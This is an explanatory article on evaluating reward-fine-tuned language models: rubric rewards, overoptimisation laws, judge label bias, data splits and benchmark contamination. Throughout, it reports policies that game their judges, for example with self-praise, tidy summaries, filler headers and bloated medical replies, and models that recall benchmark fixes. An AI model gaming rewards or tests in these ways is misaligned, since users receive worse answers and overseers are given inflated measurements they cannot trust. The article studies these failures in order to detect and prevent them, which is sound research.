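# Held-out evaluation of fine-tuned language models: rubrics, blinded grading and judges kept out of training

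## What a check after fine-tuning measures, and what it can share with training

Held-out evaluation tests a language model with prompts, grading criteria and graders that were not used in its training. It matters most for models fine-tuned with a reward. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general model to a purpose, such as answering medical questions. When fine-tuning uses a reward, a second model scores the first one's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can learn to raise that score without giving better answers, and a test that reuses the same scoring will count the higher score as an improvement. Knowing who wrote an answer can also influence a grader, and blinded grading guards against this by not telling graders which model or person wrote it.

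In the strict sense, evaluation material is held out only if developers have used it neither to train the model nor to choose between versions of it. A set of questions is no longer held out once a team has used scores on it to pick the best version.

### Fine-tuning with a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, had seven billion parameters. It produced 16 answers to each prompt on medicine or science, and these differed because a language model picks its words partly at random. A judge then gave each answer a score between 0 and 1, which is the only information about quality that reaches the policy. An update adjusted the policy to make the higher-scored answers more probable and the lower-scored ones less so, and the loop began again with new prompts.

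A judge is any model that grades answers. Some judges are reward models, which developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people (or another model) would prefer. Others are general language models with grading instructions; Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The training judge produces the scores used to update the policy. An evaluation judge only measures the policy, during or after training.

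Gunjal and colleagues updated the policy with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that most of the 2026 experiments on judged rewards also use. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of *G* answers, the judge returns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an "advantage"

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

its distance from the group's average in units of the group's spread. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, a negative one less likely. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, needed another network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect; GRPO takes the group's average instead. The advantage is therefore *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)'s "relative value of a completion to its peers", and an answer that is poor in absolute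 terms still gains if its peers scored lower.

### Why judges and rubrics came into use

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, for example by comparing the final number in a mathematical solution with the known result or by running code against a test suite. Advice to a parent whose baby has a fever cannot be checked this way, because many answers would be acceptable and a good one has to be accurate, safe, complete and clear.

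Reward models were a common substitute. Gunjal and colleagues name two drawbacks: they require large numbers of compared answers, and they tend to latch on to surface features such as length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who did the comparing. A general model that gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10 does away with the comparisons but leaves the standard for the mark unstated. A rubric states it. It is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which the judge marks as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the weight that the answer earns:

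$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad s_k \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Some rubrics also contain criteria for faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), such a criterion carries a negative weight, and an answer earns credit by avoiding the fault. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. They point out that a rule-checked reward is a special case of the rubric formula, with a single criterion that a rule can decide. Rubrics and rule-checked rewards can also be used together. In mathematics, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can penalise faulty reasoning steps that a right-or-wrong reward would miss.

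An invented example shows how such a reward can go wrong. A medical assistant is being trained on the prompt about the feverish baby, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer says when a fever in an infant needs urgent care (weight 5), it asks for the baby's age and temperature (weight 3), and it is well organised (weight 2). The judge mistakenly marks an answer as well organised if, and only if, it opens with a tidy summary. The policy samples four answers. All four give the urgent-care advice, none asks for age and temperature, and one opens with a tidy summary. That answer scores 0.7, and the other three score 0.5.

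Under GRPO the answer with the summary gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. The size of the judge's bias toward the summary hardly matters here. If the summary had added only 0.02 to the score, the advantages would have been the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores and nothing else separated the four answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), whose *Rubric Dropout* is the source of the tidy summary example, note that large rubric collections contain many generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that repeat from prompt to prompt. A policy that puts a summary at the top of every answer therefore gets the credit each time.

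### What an evaluation score is made of

After training, someone wants to know whether the assistant has improved. The usual figure is an average grade over a set of test prompts,

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i, C_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the policy's answer, $C_i$ the criteria and $J$ the grader. Prompts, criteria and grader produce the number between them, and each can be the same as in training or different. A fourth thing can sway it without appearing in the formula: what the grader knows, or believes, about who wrote the answer.

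If training and evaluation share prompts, the model may repeat answers that earned a reward in training, and the grade then measures recall. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces unreliable results in reinforcement learning to data contamination (test material in the training data).

A check that shares its criteria with training misses whatever those criteria leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this in medical training, using HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, the same kind of checklist as in training. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician criteria, which cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. The same judge, which had not supplied the training rewards, graded both, so the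 scores moved in opposite directions because the criteria differed. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

A shared grader repeats in the test every mistake that the policy learned to exploit in training. Gunjal and colleagues worked with this arrangement: they trained against GPT-4o-mini and also graded HealthBench answers with it. Their rubric-trained policy beat one trained on plain 1-to-10 marks by up to 31 per cent in relative terms, and some of that margin could be skill at satisfying this particular judge. Their other test, the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond, is less exposed, since each question has a correct option; there the margin was up to 7 per cent. (The tests differ too much for the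 difference between the two margins to measure the inflation.)

Knowing who wrote a text changes how people grade it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed identical medical advice to 2,280 members of the public under different labels. Readers found it less reliable and less empathetic when the label named an AI, alone or with a physician, than when it named only a physician. Such readers could grade the fine-tuned assistant lower than a human doctor because of its label alone.

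Labels also affect model graders' ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Average ratings were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a set was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. The items contained no prose by any of the models, so the result isolates the effect of the label, though nobody has shown that the effect is the same size for medical answers. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports shifts of up to 50 percentage points in preference scores when the labels named real models.

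### Memorised prompts and learned scoring habits

A well-known remedy for a misleading test is to use new questions. This detects ordinary overfitting, because a model that has memorised its training prompts does well on them and worse on new ones.

The tidy summary is a different failure. The assistant has learned to open with a summary because the judge then marks "well organised" as met, and it has not memorised anything about the baby with the fever. It does the same on a question about back pain that was not in training, so the score on the new prompt is as inflated as on the old one. This is reward-model overfitting, or overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a higher reward goes with higher quality. The term covers judges of every kind, including general models with a rubric.

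Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum of three terms,

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

the true quality of the answer, the judge's bias towards certain features, and random noise. The formula makes plain what fresh prompts can do. Averaging over more of them shrinks the noise. It leaves the bias term where it was, because the policy displays the rewarded feature in every answer, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

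Wang and colleagues also tested whether policies learn a bias of this sort. They added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a fixed output format. In six of eight runs the policy found the feature and exploited it. One policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. In one of the two runs where the policy did not learn the feature, the bonus was for format and the task was HealthBench, although the same bonus was learned on a set of instruction-following tasks. A weakness in the judge does harm only if the policy samples the behaviour that triggers it, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the format was too rare in medical answers for the policy to come across it in the time available.

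Yang and colleagues planted no bias in their training runs, but similar habits appeared. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. They tested their medical policy on HealthBench-Hard, whose 1,000 prompts and physician-written criteria had not been used in training. The training judge's score still rose to 72 per cent. A stronger judge from another model family, grading the same answers against the same criteria, gave at most 31.2 per cent, and its score was falling by the end. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a weak training judge's score rose on test prompts kept out of training, while the score from a panel of three stronger judges levelled off.

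The two kinds of overfitting call for different comparisons. To look for memorised prompts, an evaluator keeps the same judge and compares scores on old prompts with scores on new ones of the same difficulty. The evaluator keeps the same answers and changes the judge to check whether the model has learned a judge's scoring habits. A gap between two judges at a single moment proves little, since one may be stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap and look at whether one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, which a fixed difference in strictness cannot cause.

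## How training against a reward model separates its score from quality

When a training judge's score rises while answers get worse, that is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers had often seen this happen to reward models but had rarely measured it carefully, because human comparisons are expensive. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers compared reference summaries with summaries from policies optimised to varying degrees, and the results showed that light optimisation improved the summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted the whole curve by running the experiment without human labellers.

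### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used the proxies as judges to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold model also scored the policy's answers, but these scores were not used in training.

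They optimised the policy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy itself unchanged: it writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With *n* = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With *n* = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy's score had gone up from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score had dropped to −0.34. (With *n* = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, at 0.55. Single questions jump about like this, and the trend is smooth only on average over many.)

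The labels in this experiment are correct by definition, so it measures only how far a proxy departs from its labels. Training on human labels adds the labellers' own errors, because they sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to give them what they want.

### Distance from the starting policy

To compare degrees of optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far a policy had moved. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$,

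$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

For each answer the optimised policy gives, we can calculate how many times more probable it has become. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. If nothing has changed, the divergence is 0. At 3 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), a typical answer has become about 20 times more probable. The fitted laws use the square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, as the distance.

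For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that this common formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As *n* grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), its value when the better answer is certain. The formula is close when the model rarely repeats an answer among its *n* samples. That is plausible for long free text, so the correction probably matters little for most of the curve and more for prompts with short answers.

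### The two fitted laws

With the scores shifted so that the starting policy averages 0, the gold score $R$ followed one formula under best-of-n sampling and another under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

In both formulas, $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how fast it erodes. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and tested it on new samples up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

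The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$, with a height of $a^2/4b$. The score falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, $a - b - b\log d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$, with a height of $b$ times that distance. The score falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance.

Take invented coefficients for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and let the proxy's score rise by 1.2 for every unit of $d$. (Real proxy scores grew roughly in a straight line at larger distances, though Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted them well.)

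| Distance *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | 9.6 | −0.32 |

Between the peak and $d = 6$, the proxy's score more than doubles, while the policy loses over half of its real improvement. By $d = 8$, the policy is worse than before training. The proxy column doesn't show where true quality peaks. Even one accurate measurement of true quality wouldn't show whether the policy has passed the peak, because the policy scores about 1.0 both at $d = 1$ and just short of $d = 5$. To tell whether training has gone too far, an evaluator has to grade several checkpoints (versions of the policy saved at different points in training).

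### Why the curve turns down

The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. Answers with high proxy scores are then partly good and partly lucky. If both quantities are normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

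If noise and quality have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores four points above average is on average two points better. More noise shrinks the fraction but cannot make it negative, because it is a ratio of variances. Noise of this sort therefore makes the proxy's score exaggerate the gain, but it cannot make a higher-scoring policy worse.

The argument depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, a very high proxy score is most likely due to one enormous error. The expected quality of such answers then falls back to the average of the starting policy. Independent noise can therefore undo a gain, although in this model it does not push quality below the starting point. If the errors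 are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, optimal policies can reach any level of true quality as the constraint on KL divergence loosens.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails, based partly on a search for word sequences with extreme scores. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. Rubric scores run from 0 to 1, so heavy tails are not a good explanation for the declines in rubric training.

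Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. A proxy learns from a limited range of answers, and a pattern that holds within that range can fail outside it. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy rewards length, and optimisation keeps lengthening answers after extra length stops helping. The 10,900-character reply about a baby's fever, from the medical training experiment described earlier, looks like a case of this. In the fitted laws, regressional Goodhart accounts for the difference between the slope of the proxy's score and $a$, and extremal Goodhart accounts for most of $b$.

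### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, training can go further before quality peaks. Under reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, and $b$ fell smoothly as they grew. Even a modest fall in $b$ brings a large benefit. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises the peak's height from 1.36 to 1.79.

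More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of all sizes were hardly better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, but one pass over 8,000 different ones gave a substantially better result.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence that stronger policies do not exploit a judge faster.

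A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward so that the policy stays near its starting point. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early. At the same divergence, penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

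Another safeguard is to collect new comparisons during training and use them to train a replacement proxy. If $k$ proxies each cover an equal part of the distance, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same for each, the reinforcement-learning law gives an extra gain of $b\,d \log k$. In the example, changing the proxy once on the way to $d = 4$ would raise the true score from 1.23 to 2.61. These gains are calculated from the law, and the paper did not test them experimentally.

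KL divergence is comparable only within one method. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model, degrades in a similar way at high KL divergence.

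### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons does not protect

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training and report how often it picks the preferred answer. A good result shows that the reward model can rank answers like those in the test, but optimisation then moves the policy towards different kinds of answers, which the test did not cover.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, such a test covers few of the answers that optimization selects. The 10,000 test comparisons contain 20,000 answers, of which about 20 would be in the top thousandth by the proxy's own score. Best-of-1,000 sampling picks answers like these on every prompt, yet a proxy could misjudge all 20 and lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The test set most likely contains no answer comparable to those that best-of-60,000 sampling picks. Reinforcement learning can go even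 further, to texts that the starting policy would almost never write, such as the repeated headers and placeholder lists that Yang and colleagues found late in rubric training.

A reward model can also be mismatched with the policy from the start. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results dropped significantly when the two were trained on different prompts or built from different base models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, made the point about top-scoring answers exact. They start from a known result: for a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the judge's score. Now replace scores by ranks. Let $u$ be an answer's rank according to the judge, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $t(u)$ its rank by true quality. The average true rank of the trained policy's answers,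 which is also its win rate against the starting policy, is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

The KL divergence depends on $\beta$ alone, so an accurate judge and a bad one move the policy equally far. The two judges differ only in $t(u)$, and the exponential weight concentrates on high values of $u$. At $\beta = 0.1$, where the divergence is only 1.3 nats, the tenth of answers that the judge ranks highest gets 63 per cent of the weight. The lower half gets 0.7 per cent, so mistakes there hardly matter.

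Errors in ranking the best answers can be enough to reproduce the whole rise and fall in win rate. Suppose a judge ranks the worse half of all answers correctly and the better half in exactly reverse order. Light optimisation helps because it moves the policy away from the bad answers. Under heavy optimisation, the policy converges on the answer the judge ranks highest, which is the median answer in quality, and the win rate drops back to 50 per cent. In the opposite case, where a judge ranks only the best tenth correctly, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the policy still comes close to the best possible result at moderate divergence.

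The derivation assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores. A judge that favors tidy summaries violates that assumption, so the theorem shows where errors do harm but not how they arise. Experimental results are still consistent with it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Under PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test pairs each contained a high-ranked answer and a middling one.

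Zhang and colleagues also tested how well rubrics work in this region. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote rubrics from the prompts alone, and the study treated its direct preferences between answers as correct. The rubric scores agreed with those preferences on 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weak model but on only 40.3 per cent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so agreement can be below half. For instance, two answers to a question about a blood clot behind the eye both earned 18 of 20 points. After GPT-4.1 was shown both answers, it added a criterion that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met. Repeated refinement with pairs of strong answers raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to between 48 and 49 per cent, so the rubrics still failed to pick the preferred answer in about half of the comparisons that matter most. Policies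 trained on the refined rubrics went through the same rise and fall, but later than those trained on the original rubrics.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. For a proxy trained on $M$ comparisons and a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

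$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The minimum combines two limits. Even with a perfect judge, training cannot improve a policy by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ within a divergence of $K$. This limit is linear in the distance $d = \sqrt{K}$, which matches the straight-line rise at the start of the earlier curves. The second limit comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and nothing is known about the rest. The policy can therefore at most find the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt, and the best of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

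The divergence budget should therefore grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. The returns are small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation achieved. The predicted formula accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, though plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the data grew in variety as well as amount. They used only best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, and left human labels and actual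 policy training to future work.

The new law gives an upper bound, which levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down. A developer can use it to decide how much further to train when more comparisons become available. It does not give the distance at which a particular policy starts to get worse, because that depends on the proxy's errors. Finding that distance requires grades from a source other than the proxy.

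## Holding out the prompts and limiting how often they are used

An evaluation needs new prompts to rule out recall, even though they cannot expose a learned scoring habit by themselves. Developers therefore have to keep the test prompts out of training and limit how many decisions they base on the scores.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide their prompts into three parts. The policy learns from the training set. Developers score it repeatedly on the validation set to choose settings, decide when to stop and pick a checkpoint. They save the test set for the end and score only the chosen version on it. The version with the highest validation score usually got it partly by luck, so developers need the test set to measure how good that version is.

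In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) split about 100,000 questions into 70 per cent for training and 15 per cent each for validation and testing. A language model had written the questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria, from scientific and technical documents.

Developers should divide their sources before generating training data, because they often get several items out of one source. Suppose each document yields five questions, and a developer splits the finished questions at random in the proportions above. For any test question, the probability that the other four questions from its document all fall outside the training set is $0.3^4$, or 0.8 per cent, so nearly every test question comes from a document that the policy has trained on. Splitting the documents before writing the questions avoids this. Paraphrases, reference answers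 and the comparisons that train a reward model should also be produced after the split.

Bhattarai and colleagues describe a random split of finished questions and do not say whether they kept questions from the same document in the same split. Any leak between the splits is probably small, since they report about as many documents as questions.

### Splitting by source, topic, country or date

A random split produces test prompts that closely resemble the training prompts, so it measures how the policy does on more questions of the same kind. Users will also ask other kinds, and a developer can test for these by holding out a whole group of prompts. For the medical assistant, this could be every question about skin conditions, or every question from one country, where the emergency number and the names of medicines differ. Holding out all prompts written after a certain date also guards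 against recall, provided that the policy's training data end before that date.

A held-out group of prompts can be harder or easier than the rest, so the developer should also score the model before fine-tuning on the same prompts and compare gains rather than final scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how much the source of prompts can matter. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They fine-tuned a model with a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same site, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Performance on other tasks improved little. A developer who trained and tested only on Arena prompts would not discover that the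 large gain was mostly confined to them.

LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a model, so the result does not show that a developer could gain as much on the live site. This is a fair limit on the leaderboard claim, but it does not affect the contrast between ArenaHard and the other tasks.

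However the prompts are split, some test prompts will have near-duplicates in the training set, because people ask the same things in slightly different words. A common check compares short word sequences. "My baby has a fever, what should I do?" contains seven three-word sequences, and the same question with "a high fever" contains eight. They share five of the ten distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.5, which is high enough to flag the pair. "Our six-month-old is running a temperature, any advice?" shares none, although it asks the same thing. To catch paraphrases like this, developers use a model that turns each text into a vector, with similar meanings close together, and use their judgement to decide how close two texts must be to count as duplicates. It is better to delete the training copy than the test copy, because otherwise the test would lose its most common questions.

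### How test prompts get into training data

Developers train large models on text from the web, which includes public benchmarks and the material used to build them. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. Each problem gives a model a bug report, and the model must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

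OpenAI first noticed a problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not call for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then searched for recall systematically. It gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, original fix and tests of each problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details of the problem out of a target model and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model graded how much new information about the problem each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's messages had not disclosed too much, and OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the published examples. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude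 Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all three reproduced details of some problems or fixes.

Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini received only a problem's identifier and returned details of the description and the exact pattern the fix introduced. Claude quoted a comment in the code word for word. But GPT-5.2's prompt already contained most of the bug report's title. The model also placed the two new lines earlier in the function than the original programmer did, although OpenAI calls its answer the exact fix.

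Recall like this proves that a model saw some of the material in training, but it does not show how many problems the model saw or how much that raised its score. OpenAI says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gives no figure.

Faulty tests made it more useful for a model to recall problems from training. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a function name, and others checked for features that it did not describe. If the faulty problems could be solved only with prior knowledge, a model without it could not score above about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

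For public benchmarks, OpenAI advises password protection and canary strings, unique markers that let developers find a benchmark's files in their training data and remove them. Neither would have been enough here, because the projects themselves publish the bug fixes and release notes. OpenAI also recommends tests that experts write privately. In the meantime it switched to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same search found fewer and milder traces and no complete fix. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and now estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

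Sending private prompts to a model on another company's servers reveals them to that company. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. Singh and colleagues themselves received 5.9 per cent of the site's prompts with one model and 19.4 per cent with three. Using a hosted judge is riskier because it also reveals the grading criteria. Teams can avoid this by running both the policy and the judge on their own machines, or by using a provider whose contract forbids it from keeping the data.

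Keeping prompts secret also prevents outsiders from looking for faults like those that the engineers found in SWE-bench Verified. Secrecy does not prevent all overfitting either, because some kinds can happen even if no specific prompts leak. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on evaluators who hide part of their process, warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on a leaderboard.

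### New prompts, same judge

Bhattarai and colleagues kept their training, validation and test prompts separate, but the same judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, supplied the training reward and graded the validation and test answers. The judge received the rubric and the source passage, while the eight-billion-parameter model being trained received only the question. The researchers also ran four benchmarks that had fixed answers and were unrelated to the training documents.

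| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out rubrics, graded by the training judge | 26.1 | 71.7 |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (harder science) | 24.2 | 32.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |

During training, the reward on validation prompts rose along with the reward on training prompts, and the gap between them stayed bounded. The earlier formula, which splits a judge's score into true quality $q$, bias $B$ and noise, shows what this establishes. With enough prompts to average out the noise, the gap is

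$$(q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{val}}) + (B_{\text{train}} - B_{\text{val}}).$$

If the policy had memorised good answers to its training prompts, the first difference would grow. A learned habit such as the tidy summary would raise both bias terms equally, so they would cancel. A bounded gap is therefore good evidence against memorisation but no evidence against a learned scoring habit.

Bhattarai and colleagues claim only that the gains are not confined to the training prompts. They concede that held-out reward from the same judge family "does not by itself rule out judge-specific reward hacking", and that they have not yet compared their judge with people or with other judges. The medical experiment by Yang and colleagues showed that such reward hacking can happen.

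The four benchmarks are useful because they have fixed answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. They suggest some improvement, but the evidence is modest. Before training, the policy scored about 25 per cent on both GPQA sets, the same as guessing among four options. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the gain there amounts to 16 more correct answers, and it comes from a single training run.

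Bhattarai and colleagues also used reward on held-out prompts to choose which checkpoint to report. With 15,000 prompts, noise could have inflated the chosen checkpoint's score only slightly. But the reward came from the same judge used in training, so if the policy had learned to exploit that judge, the highest-scoring checkpoint may come well after true quality peaked.

### Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints

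Chance affects scores more when the validation set is smaller. Suppose a team saves 20 equally good checkpoints and tests each on about 770 pass-or-fail prompts. If half the answers pass, each score has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1.8 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring checkpoint looks about 3.4 points better than it is.

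| Equally good checkpoints | Average inflation of the winner's score (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, as in best-of-n sampling. The team chooses among checkpoints instead of answers and uses the validation score as its proxy.

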